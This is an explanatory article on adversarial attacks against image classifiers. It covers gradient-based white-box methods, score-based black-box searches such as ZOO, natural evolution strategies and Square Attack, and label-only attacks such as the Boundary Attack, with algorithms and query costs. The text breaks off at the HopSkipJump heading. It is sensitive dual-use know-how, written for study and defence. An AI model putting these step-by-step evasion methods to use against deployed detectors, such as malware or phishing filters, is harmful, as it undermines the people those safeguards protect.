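# Black-box and transfer attacks on neural networks: how much an attacker gains from knowing the target's internals

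## What is an adversarial attack, and what can the attacker know about the target?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The change is called a perturbation, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. In the usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, a neural network correctly labels a picture of a panda. Someone then alters the pixels so slightly that a person still sees the same panda, but the network gives a different label. Researchers have attacked speech recognisers, malware detectors and video classifiers in similar ways, according to a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025), but image classifiers are the most widely studied.

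A white-box attacker has the target's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the network computes. A black-box attacker doesn't have them and has to work from the target's answers or from another network. The white-box attacker seems clearly better off, but it is much less clear by how much, or which part of the knowledge gives the advantage.

### What an image classifier computes

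An image enters the network as a list of numbers between 0 and 1: one per pixel for a grey picture, three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, comes to 150,528 numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this list as $x$ and the network as a function $F$ that returns one number per class. The network first produces a raw number $z_i$ for each class $i$, which researchers call a logit, and then applies the softmax function:

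$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier's confidence scores are all positive and add up to 1, and its label is the class with the highest score. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in many of the experiments, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier for it computes 1,000 scores and one label for each picture.

Training also requires a measure of error, called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class. For a picture of a panda, a score of 0.9 for "panda" gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker raises it by changing the picture without altering the weights.

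The most useful thing for an attacker to have is the gradient, a list giving the rate at which the loss changes when each of the 150,528 input numbers changes a little. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, but it requires the weights.

### How large a change counts, and what counts as success

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an input, because replacing a picture of a panda with one of a bus would also change the label but wouldn't count as an attack. This limit is called the perturbation budget and is usually written $\epsilon$. In the common definition, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a changed input $x'$ is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong and its distance from the natural input $x$ is at most $\epsilon$.

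Most work measures that distance in one of two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ ("l-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single number, so an attacker with a limit of $\epsilon$ may change every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$. The $\ell_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

*VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of classifiers trained to resist attack, uses the standard budgets. In $\ell_\infty$ these are 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 4/255 means four steps up or down. The $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The two kinds of budget permit different changes. Moving every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 covers an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.7, far over 0.5. But the $\ell_2$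 budget lets an attacker move one number by half its range, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids.

Carlini and colleagues admit that such budgets match real threats poorly. Someone who writes a malicious program needs it to keep working, but doesn't need the change to be small. The researchers still defend the budgets because these limits are precise, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

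Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, that means 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on which label the attacker chooses, and Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target class, the easiest class and the hardest class. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack causes the wanted error. Including pictures that the model already got wrong inflates this rate, so experiments usually start from pictures it labels correctly.

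### Attacks with full access

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than modern neural networks. NIST traces attacks on simple spam filters to 2004. Around 2013, two groups independently developed attacks that use gradients. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Such a detector computes a score that is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attack uses the score's gradient to lower it while keeping the file within a fixed distance of the original.

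Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ change to an image that would produce a label of their choice, and altered a set of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one "ostrich". They also noticed that some of the examples worked on networks they had trained separately.

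One of their comparisons shows that the damage depends much more on the direction of the change, which the gradient provides, than on its size. On pictures of handwritten digits, computed changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel cut a small network's accuracy on its training pictures from 100% to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, about 50% larger, caused no errors.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a reason. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Each change is tiny, but they all raise the total, so the effect grows with the number of inputs. Changes in random directions mostly cancel. If the weights are all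 about the same size, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in a random direction typically changes the total by only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which for 150,528 inputs is almost 400 times less.

Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it for the same trick to work. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

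Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $L$ the loss, and $\nabla_x L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. "Sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. The method finds whether raising or lowering each number in the picture increases the loss, then moves all of them at once by the full budget. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the wanted label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, the method gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A budget of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger network, gave to a photograph.

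The weak point is that the gradient holds only near the picture where the attacker computed it. After one large jump the best direction may have changed. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

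Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows. If a step leaves the allowed region around $x$, the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the picture back to the nearest point inside. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means clipping every number to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point in the region, and the attacker can repeat it from other starting points.

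The extra steps greatly increase the attack's success rate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran both kinds of attack on ResNet-50, a common image network, with a generous budget of 16/255. The one-step method succeeded on 49.2% of pictures, while a ten-step version, which is projected gradient descent without the random start, succeeded on 99.6%.

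More steps and restarts seem to add little after that. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses for any one picture were nearly the same. They conjectured from these experiments, which used small pictures, that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture does not cover attackers who use something other than gradients.

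### Why full access is the baseline

Security engineers have long assumed that the enemy knows how the system works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives this as a reason why white-box tests became the most common kind, along with the fact that they allow the strongest attacks. An attacker with the weights can run a private copy of the target and send it unlimited inputs, so they can do anything a black-box attacker can. A model that resists every white-box attacker therefore also resists every black-box attacker, but the reverse doesn't follow.

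However, the argument applies to the best possible white-box attacker, and a particular attack may be much weaker. Some defences make a model's gradient useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues warn that it has made weak defences look strong.

Full access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a successful attack. In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and teach it to label the attacked pictures correctly. On ImageNet, the models hardened this way in *VanillaBench* still label between 26% and 64% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

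### The ladder of access

An attacker may know the target's full weights, nothing about it, or any of several levels in between. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, describes most of the levels of knowledge below and is the source of the black-box examples.

| What the attacker gets | Example | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, and so the gradient | A model that anyone can download | White-box |
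| The scores for all classes | A model sealed in secure hardware on the attacker's own machine | Score-based |
| The scores for the few likeliest classes | Google's Cloud Vision service | Score-based |
| The label only | A face recognition tool that returns "match" or "mismatch" | Decision-based |
| No answers before the final attempt | A malware scanner on a victim's computer | Transfer |

A query is one input sent to the target and the answer it returns. Queries can cost money, run into rate limits or raise suspicion, so most studies cap the number an attack can use. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls this cap $Q$ and treats score-based attacks as generally stronger than decision-based ones.

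One backward pass gives a white-box attacker 150,528 numbers that indicate how to change an ImageNet picture. A query that returns every class score gives 1,000 numbers, none of which indicates how to change the picture. A query that returns only the label gives at most about ten bits, because the label is one of 1,000 choices. A typical label query reveals far less, because a small change to the picture usually leaves the label the same.

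An attacker who cannot query the target needs a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the target. In a transfer attack, they build the adversarial example on the surrogate, where they have full access, and send it to the target in the hope that it works there too. A hybrid attack uses both a surrogate and queries to the target.

Suya and colleagues sort attacks along four axes. Two are the attacker's queries to the target and the detail of the feedback. The other two are the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Quality means how much that data overlaps with the target's training data, which can be not at all, partly or completely. Quantity means whether there is enough data to train a decent model.

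An attacker who downloads a public, pretrained ImageNet classifier may have no data but still benefits from the data used to train it. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such an attacker as having no initial data, and judge data quality by the downloaded model's training data.

Research has covered some kinds of attacker knowledge much more than others. The most explored case is a transfer attack in which the surrogate's training data closely matches the target's. This match helps the attacker a lot, even though the attacker is described as knowing nothing about the target. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for services that return just the top scores, although many commercial services work that way. They found none for an attacker with plenty of loosely related data, which they consider perhaps the most realistic case. They also found papers that compare attacks without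 accounting for differences in what the attackers know.

### Three ways to know a target

"Black-box" is a loose term. NIST uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights, while Suya and colleagues call the same attacker black-box. Biggio and colleagues list five things an attacker might know about the target: the training data, how the system turns real objects into numbers, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model itself, and feedback from it.

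It can mean having the target's internals. This is the white-box case, and the gradient it provides is the target's own.

Knowing the target can also mean having a model that behaves like it. Biggio and colleagues' "limited knowledge" attacker collects data similar to the target's, trains a surrogate on it and uses the surrogate's gradient to craft the attack. If the attacker can query the target, they can use its outputs as training labels. This is a form of model extraction, which means rebuilding a model's function or weights from its outputs. The surrogate's weights may be very different from the target's, but the attack can still work if the same small input changes cause both models to make mistakes.

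Or it can mean knowing what kind of thing the target is, before sending it a single query. Statisticians call this sort of background knowledge a prior. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The people behind those pages had not optimised anything. They had cropped, masked or blurred images, which takes only a general idea of how such detectors work. (The detector passed uncertain cases on to human analysts, so these were not clean escapes.)

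An attacker can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Someone could hold a network's weights and follow its gradient with no idea what the network is for, and the phishers had a rough idea of the detector without any weights. An attacker with enough queries could also skip the modelling, try changes more or less blindly and keep the ones that help. The useful measure of the internals, a surrogate or a prior is how much each adds to that query feedback.

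## How can an attacker search with nothing but the target's scores?

A score-based attacker can't see the gradient, so they have to change the input, send it to the target and check whether the scores moved in the desired direction. An example small enough to work by hand shows how much of the gradient this recovers.

### A classifier with four weights

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies four input numbers by the weights (0.5, −1, 0.25, 2) and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The input (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.25) scores 0.30, so the classifier puts it in class A. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.1.

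For a linear model, the weights are the gradient of the score. A white-box attacker reads their signs, raises the second number by 0.1 and lowers the other three by 0.1. Each change lowers the score, and together they lower it by 0.1 × (0.5 + 1 + 0.25 + 2) = 0.375. The new score is −0.075, so the label flips to B.

A black-box attacker sees only the score. They query the original input, then raise one number at a time by 0.1:

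| Query | Score | Change | Sign of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.300 | | |
| First number raised | 0.350 | +0.050 | + |
| Second number raised | 0.200 | −0.100 | − |
| Third number raised | 0.325 | +0.025 | + |
| Fourth number raised | 0.500 | +0.200 | + |

After five queries this attacker has the same four signs and makes exactly the same attack.

The attacker didn't need to get all four signs right. With the wrong sign for the third weight, which is the smallest, the score would still fall by 0.325 and the label would still flip. Of the 16 ways to move all four numbers by 0.1, two flip the label, so a blind guess works one time in eight.

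This is harder with image networks, because they have hundreds of thousands of inputs instead of four, and the attacker has to measure the gradient again as the picture changes.

### One number at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, applied the procedure from the toy case to neural networks. The name stands for "zeroth order optimization", which means optimising a function using only its values. To estimate how the loss $f$ depends on input number $i$, the attacker nudges that number up and down by a tiny amount $h$ and compares the results:

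$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $h$ was 0.0001.

Estimating gradients this way takes far too many queries. Inception-v3, a common ImageNet classifier, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. At two queries per number, one gradient takes 536,406 queries. The one-sided version from the toy case reuses the original score but still needs 268,204, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

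Chen and colleagues therefore estimated only part of the gradient at a time. Their attack picks 128 input numbers at random, estimates the slope for each, adjusts them and picks again. For large pictures, it also searches for a small noise image, 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it to cover the picture, which reduces the numbers to find from 268,203 to 3,072. If the coarse noise isn't enough, the attack moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128, and uses more of its queries on the regions where the noise has changed most.

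On small pictures, this worked about as well as a white-box attack. Untargeted attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than the white-box attacker's. On Inception-v3, it succeeded on 88.9% of pictures, against 100% for the white-box attack, and its changes were about three times as large. Each attempt on Inception-v3 used at most 384,000 queries, fewer than estimating one full gradient would take.

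Targeted attacks on large pictures were much harder. Chen and colleagues chose a photograph of a bagel that had resisted their untargeted attack and tried to make Inception-v3 label it "grand piano". They succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. The attack failed without the gradual move from coarse to fine noise.

### Random directions

An attacker can also change every pixel at once in a random pattern and measure the score's slope along that pattern. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) did this with natural evolution strategies, an existing method for optimising functions whose gradient is unavailable.

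Let $F(x)$ be the score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the confidence in a target class. The method works with the average of $F$ over a cloud of random points around $x$, instead of $F$ at $x$ itself. Each point is $\theta = x + \sigma u$, where $u$ is a list of random numbers from the standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is a small constant. If $\pi(\theta|x)$ is the probability density of the cloud, the gradient of the average is

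$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}[F(\theta)] = \int F(\theta)\, \nabla_x \pi(\theta|x)\, d\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta)\, \nabla_x \log \pi(\theta|x)\right]$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. The only gradient on the right-hand side is that of the log density, which the attacker knows because they chose the cloud, so they don't need the gradient of $F$. For a normal distribution, $\nabla_x \log \pi(\theta|x)$ equals $u/\sigma$. The attacker can estimate the gradient by multiplying each random pattern $u$ by the score it produced, averaging the products, and dividing by $\sigma$.

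This simple version is very noisy. Each score consists mostly of $F(x)$, the part that all the points share, which carries no information about direction. Antithetic sampling removes it by using the patterns in mirrored pairs, $u$ and $-u$, and taking the difference:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x - \sigma u_i)\right] u_i$$

Each pair shows whether the score rises or falls along $u_i$, and how steeply. The attacker estimates the gradient by averaging the patterns, each weighted by its slope, then uses the sign of this estimate in projected gradient descent, as a white-box attacker would use the sign of the true gradient.

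Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each step, one pair for each of 25 random patterns, which is very few for a space of 268,203 dimensions. The cosine between the estimated and true gradients is typically about $\sqrt{25/268{,}203}$, or 0.01. A cosine of 1 means two directions agree and 0 means they are perpendicular, so each step is almost perpendicular to the best direction.

Even so, many slightly helpful steps add up. With a budget of 0.05, the attack made Inception-v3 give a randomly chosen wrong label on 99.2% of 1,000 pictures, at a median of 11,550 queries. That is about 230 steps, and the whole attack costs about 2% of one coordinate-by-coordinate gradient. (The same group also built versions for targets that reveal only the top score or only the label, which need far more queries.)

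### What an attacker can know about a gradient in advance

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, studied whether a better estimator can get more out of the same queries. They first tested how accurate a gradient estimate needs to be. They used the gradient's true signs for a random 20% of the input values, set the other signs at random and took one step of size 0.05. This fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, because the random signs mostly cancelled out.

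They then argued that natural evolution strategies are already close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient. Each measured slope gives one linear equation about it, so 100 slopes give 100 equations for 268,203 unknowns, and infinitely many gradients fit. Least squares, the standard statistical method, picks the smallest of them, and no other estimator that fits the measurements has a lower error. In a space this large, random patterns are nearly perpendicular to each other, which makes the two methods' formulas almost identical. (The explicit bound in the paper is too loose to show this. For 100 queries it allows a gap larger than the gap could ever be.)

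The argument assumes that the gradient could be any list of numbers at all. Gradients of image classifiers are more predictable than that, and Ilyas and colleagues used two regularities as priors:

- **Gradients change slowly during an attack.** From one step to the next, the cosine between them was about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good first guess for the next one.
- **Neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.** The attacker can treat a tile of 6 by 6 pixels as one unknown, which cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of 36. ZOO's enlarged noise image relied on the same regularity.

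In the toy case, an attacker who already knew that the third and fourth weights had the same sign could have saved a query by raising both input numbers together.

To use these priors, the attacker keeps a running guess of the gradient, $v$, with one entry per tile and colour. In each round they draw a random pattern $u$ and query the target twice, first with the picture moved along $v$ plus a little of $u$, then along $v$ minus a little of $u$. They shift $v$ towards whichever raised the loss more, move the picture a step along $v$, and carry $v$ into the next round. The method is named after bandit problems, in which a player learns the payoff of only the option they choose.

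Ilyas and colleagues compared the methods on Inception-v3, using untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks capped at 10,000 queries. Natural evolution strategies failed on 22.2% of pictures. Carrying the guess forward cut this to 11.6%, and adding tiles cut it to 4.6%. On the pictures where natural evolution strategies succeeded, the mean number of queries fell from 1,735 to 1,214 with the first prior and to 703 with both. The priors didn't reduce failures in $\ell_2$ attacks on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, where the bandit method failed on 17.2% of pictures and natural evolution strategies failed on 11.6%.

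### Square Attack

The methods so far all estimate a gradient and follow it. An attacker can instead try changes and keep those that help. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) showed that this works better if the attacker tries the right kinds of change.

Their $\ell_\infty$ attack builds on an observation from earlier work, that successful perturbations usually move every number by the full budget, up or down. That leaves only the signs to find, as in the toy case. The attack goes like this:

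1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each of the three colours by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. Query the target. Stop if the label is wrong.
3. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random and apply it to the whole square, replacing what was there.
4. Query the target again. Keep the square if it reduced the correct class's lead over the next-best class, and otherwise undo it.
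5. Repeat from step 3, with smaller squares as the attack goes on.

The squares start at 5% of the picture's area, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. Their area halves after round 10, again after round 50, and so on, until they are about 3 pixels wide.

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. For comparison, they ran the bandit method and SignHunter, which searches for the gradient's signs by dividing the picture into smaller and smaller blocks. They first fixed an error in the bandit method's published code that had distorted the choice of test pictures. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

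| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit method | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

Square Attack never failed on ResNet-50, where it needed a median of 11 queries per image. On VGG-16, the median was 1 query. The attack also beats white-box attacks on some hardened models.

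### Why squares and stripes work

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the attack on ResNet-50, changing one part of it at a time. "Scattered pixels" means changing as many pixels as the square would contain, but at random locations.

| Shape of each change | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Random for every pixel | Random pixels | 393 | 132 |
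| Scattered pixels | Random for every pixel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for every pixel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random pixels | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Every version eventually fooled the network on every picture. Plain trial and error therefore succeeds within this budget, and the design improves only the speed, by a factor of more than five.

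The squares account for most of the fall in the mean because of how a convolutional network processes an image. Its first layer slides small filters across the image, each computing a weighted sum over a small square patch, such as 3 by 3 pixels. A change affects a filter's output most if it covers the whole patch. For a fixed number of pixels, a square contains the largest number of whole patches. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 patches of 3 by 3, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 by 18 strip contains none. This argument doesn't depend on the filters' weights, which the attacker doesn't know.

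Using one sign per colour helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which the bandit method also relied on. If the gradient is the same across a 50 by 50 square, a uniform change moves the loss about 50 times as far as random signs typically would. Half of the uniform squares move the loss the wrong way, but the attacker detects each of these with one query and undoes it.

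With scattered pixels, the stripes left the mean almost unchanged, at 401 against 393, but cut the median from 132 to 48. They seem to help mostly with pictures that are easy to attack, where much of the attack's success comes from a good first guess. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they had found that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns.

Square Attack uses only general knowledge about convolutional networks. It contains no information about the weights of ResNet-50 or VGG-16, yet it needs many fewer queries than methods that try to measure the particular network's gradient. On VGG-16 the median was one query, because random stripes fooled the network on the first try for at least half the pictures. An attacker who got no feedback would have succeeded on those pictures too.

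The knowledge that stripes and squares work came from experiments on networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues did their design experiments on ResNet-50, so the results for that network may be slightly better than the attack would achieve on one they hadn't used. But the same settings also worked on the other two networks and on three networks with dilated filters, which leave gaps between the pixels they read. On those three, the mean was between 48 and 86 queries, and the attack never failed.

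The first guess is much less effective when the budget is smaller. A budget of 0.05 allows changes of almost 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, which are visible. With a budget of 4 steps, the median number of queries rose from 1 to 115 on VGG-16 and from 11 to 213 on ResNet-50, although the attack still succeeded on more than 99% of pictures for both.

Targeted attacks also need far more queries. On Inception-v3, with the budget back at 0.05, the median was 2,859 queries for a randomly chosen target label, against 24 for any wrong label. Natural evolution strategies had needed 11,550 for a similar targeted attack, so the prior still helps. But an attacker who knows what disturbs convolutional networks in general can learn only from the scores which disturbance leads to a particular label, such as "grand piano".

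Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker can't change every pixel by the full amount and has to reduce the change in one place to increase it in another. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore designed a separate version of their attack with softer-edged squares. It needed a mean of 616 queries on ResNet-50, and the choice of starting point made little difference.

### Score-based attacks in 2025 and 2026

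Square Attack is still a standard comparison for new methods, and several of them keep parts of its design. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) keeps the squares but moves a group of candidate perturbations together instead of improving a single one. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) changes whole areas of the picture, as Square Attack does, but bases their boundaries on the picture's content.

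Other work aims at smaller changes. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compared a new general-purpose optimiser with Square Attack on 100 pictures from each of three collections. Square Attack succeeded on every picture. The optimiser made much smaller changes and also succeeded on all the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, but not on all the ImageNet ones. The two attacks had different goals, since Square Attack is designed to make the largest change allowed and stops at the first success.

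Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, make each query more useful by drawing on the results of all earlier ones. Their attack, RIBA, trains a network with only six hidden units to predict how well a given perturbation will work on one particular picture. The attacker uses this predictor to improve the perturbation without querying the target, then tests the result on the target. The predictor is a kind of model of the target, but it covers only one picture and is trained from scratch for each new one.

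| Target | Square Attack, mean and median queries | RIBA, mean and median queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 147, 67 | 107, 50 |
| Inception-v3 on ImageNet, budget 0.05 | 221, 31 | 239, 66 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, budget 0.05 | 204, 102 | 311, 79 |

Both attacks succeeded on at least 99% of pictures in every row. On Inception-v3, Square Attack needed fewer queries on typical pictures, but RIBA needed fewer on the hardest 5%, with a median of 1,484 against Square Attack's 2,442. This fits the idea that a prior helps most at the start, while feedback matters more when the first guesses fail.

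ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which, unlike a convolutional network, doesn't slide small filters across the picture. Square Attack's median on ViT-B/16 was more than three times its median on Inception-v3. Krone and colleagues attribute this to the attack's striped start, which its designers built for convolutional networks before vision transformers existed. But the mean was about the same on both networks, so the rest of the search seems to carry over fairly well.

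Like ZOO, RIBA uses the logarithms of the scores, which make small changes in a low score easier to see. With the raw scores instead, the mean number of queries on CIFAR-10 rose from 107 to 579.

Query counts this low apply only to targets that reveal their scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, reports that the strongest of these attacks need dozens of queries per adversarial example, while attacks that see only the label need thousands.

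The priors in these attacks are simple rules about pixels, but an attacker can now get a much richer prior from general-purpose AI models. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) use a language model that accepts images to suggest plausible edits to a photograph's background, its weather, or its materials and colours. An image editor carries out the edits, and the target's scores show which came closest to causing an error. The language model then refines the best suggestion, and the attack also tries combining edits. A check rejects results that look unnatural or change the main object.

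Limited to 100 queries, this attack fooled eight ImageNet classifiers on 78% to 98% of pictures. Successful attacks took a mean of about 6 to 14 queries, depending on the classifier. Song and colleagues didn't train either model for the attack or build a surrogate of the target. Their query counts aren't comparable with Square Attack's, because new weather or a new background changes a picture far more than a budget of 0.05 allows.

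## How many queries does the missing gradient cost?

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues measured how many queries an attacker needs without the gradient. They attacked Inception-v3 with three levels of feedback, each time trying to force a randomly chosen wrong label within a perturbation budget of 0.05.

| Feedback | Success rate | Median queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All class scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | 6 minutes |
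| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | 28 minutes |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 25 hours |

The costs assume $2.40 per thousand queries, which the image recognition company Clarifai then charged for one of its services. The times assume 1,800 queries per minute, which was the limit on Google's Cloud Vision service according to *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019). The last row comes from only 100 pictures, and the other two from 1,000 each.

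The top row is the previous section's attack with natural evolution strategies. The other two attacks start from a photograph of the target class, because otherwise the wanted label would never appear in the answers, and move it towards the original picture while keeping that label. When no scores were available, Ilyas and colleagues sent many noisy copies of the current picture and used the share that kept the wanted label as a substitute score. Each substitute score required many queries, and each gradient estimate required many of these scores.

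Later attacks needed fewer queries. Square Attack cut the count in the top row to a median of 2,859, and the count for label-only attacks fell much further. In 2019, Chen and colleagues reported that their label-only attack needed tens of thousands of queries for a targeted attack on ImageNet with changes too small to see.

*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet pictures within only 5,000 queries when the attacker had one photograph of the target class, and on 77.4% when the attacker had 30. However, it used a perturbation limit of 0.2, which is four times the limit in the table and permits plainly visible changes. The tests differ too much for an exact ratio, but the number of queries needed for a targeted label-only attack has fallen from millions to tens of thousands.

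### How much information one label carries

A label chosen from 1,000 classes can carry about ten bits, but the attacker mostly wants the answer to a yes-or-no question: does this picture get the wrong label yet? If the probability of "yes" is $p$, the answer carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is one bit when $p$ is a half, 0.08 bits when it is one in a hundred and 0.01 bits when it is one in a thousand. Close to the original photograph, small changes almost never alter the label, so queries there are nearly worthless. The useful place to ask is the decision boundary, the surface where the label switches. A small random change to a picture on the boundary is about equally likely to land on either side, so each query gives almost a full bit.

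If the 150,528 signs of an ImageNet picture's gradient were independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, learning all of them would take at least that many yes-or-no queries. But in the one-step test from the previous section, a random 20% of the signs was enough to fool the classifier on most pictures. That lowers the minimum to about 30,000 queries, or fewer if neighbouring pixels tend to share a sign.

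### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first decision-based attack that worked on large image networks. Earlier attacks started from the original picture and looked for a wrong label. The Boundary Attack starts from a wrong label and looks for the original picture:

1. Start with a picture that already gets a wrong label. Random noise will do for an untargeted attack, and a targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class.
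2. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original picture the same.
3. Take a smaller step towards the original picture.
4. Query the target. Keep the new picture if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.
5. Repeat until no step towards the original succeeds.

The attack adjusts its step sizes. If the sideways steps are small enough, the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, and about half of the steps should produce images that still get the wrong label. When far fewer do, the attack shortens the steps, and otherwise it lengthens them. Brendel and colleagues chose this rule for geometric reasons, but a yes-or-no answer also carries the most information when the success rate is one half.

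The Boundary Attack's final pictures were about as close to the originals as those from white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its median squared change was smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack and about a third larger than that of DeepFool, another white-box method. But DeepFool ran the network forwards only about 7 times and backwards 37 times per picture. The Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries and used most of them on the last small improvements. In one targeted example, a picture that the network labelled "dalmatian" already looked clearly like a cat after about 10,000 queries.

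### HopSkipJump

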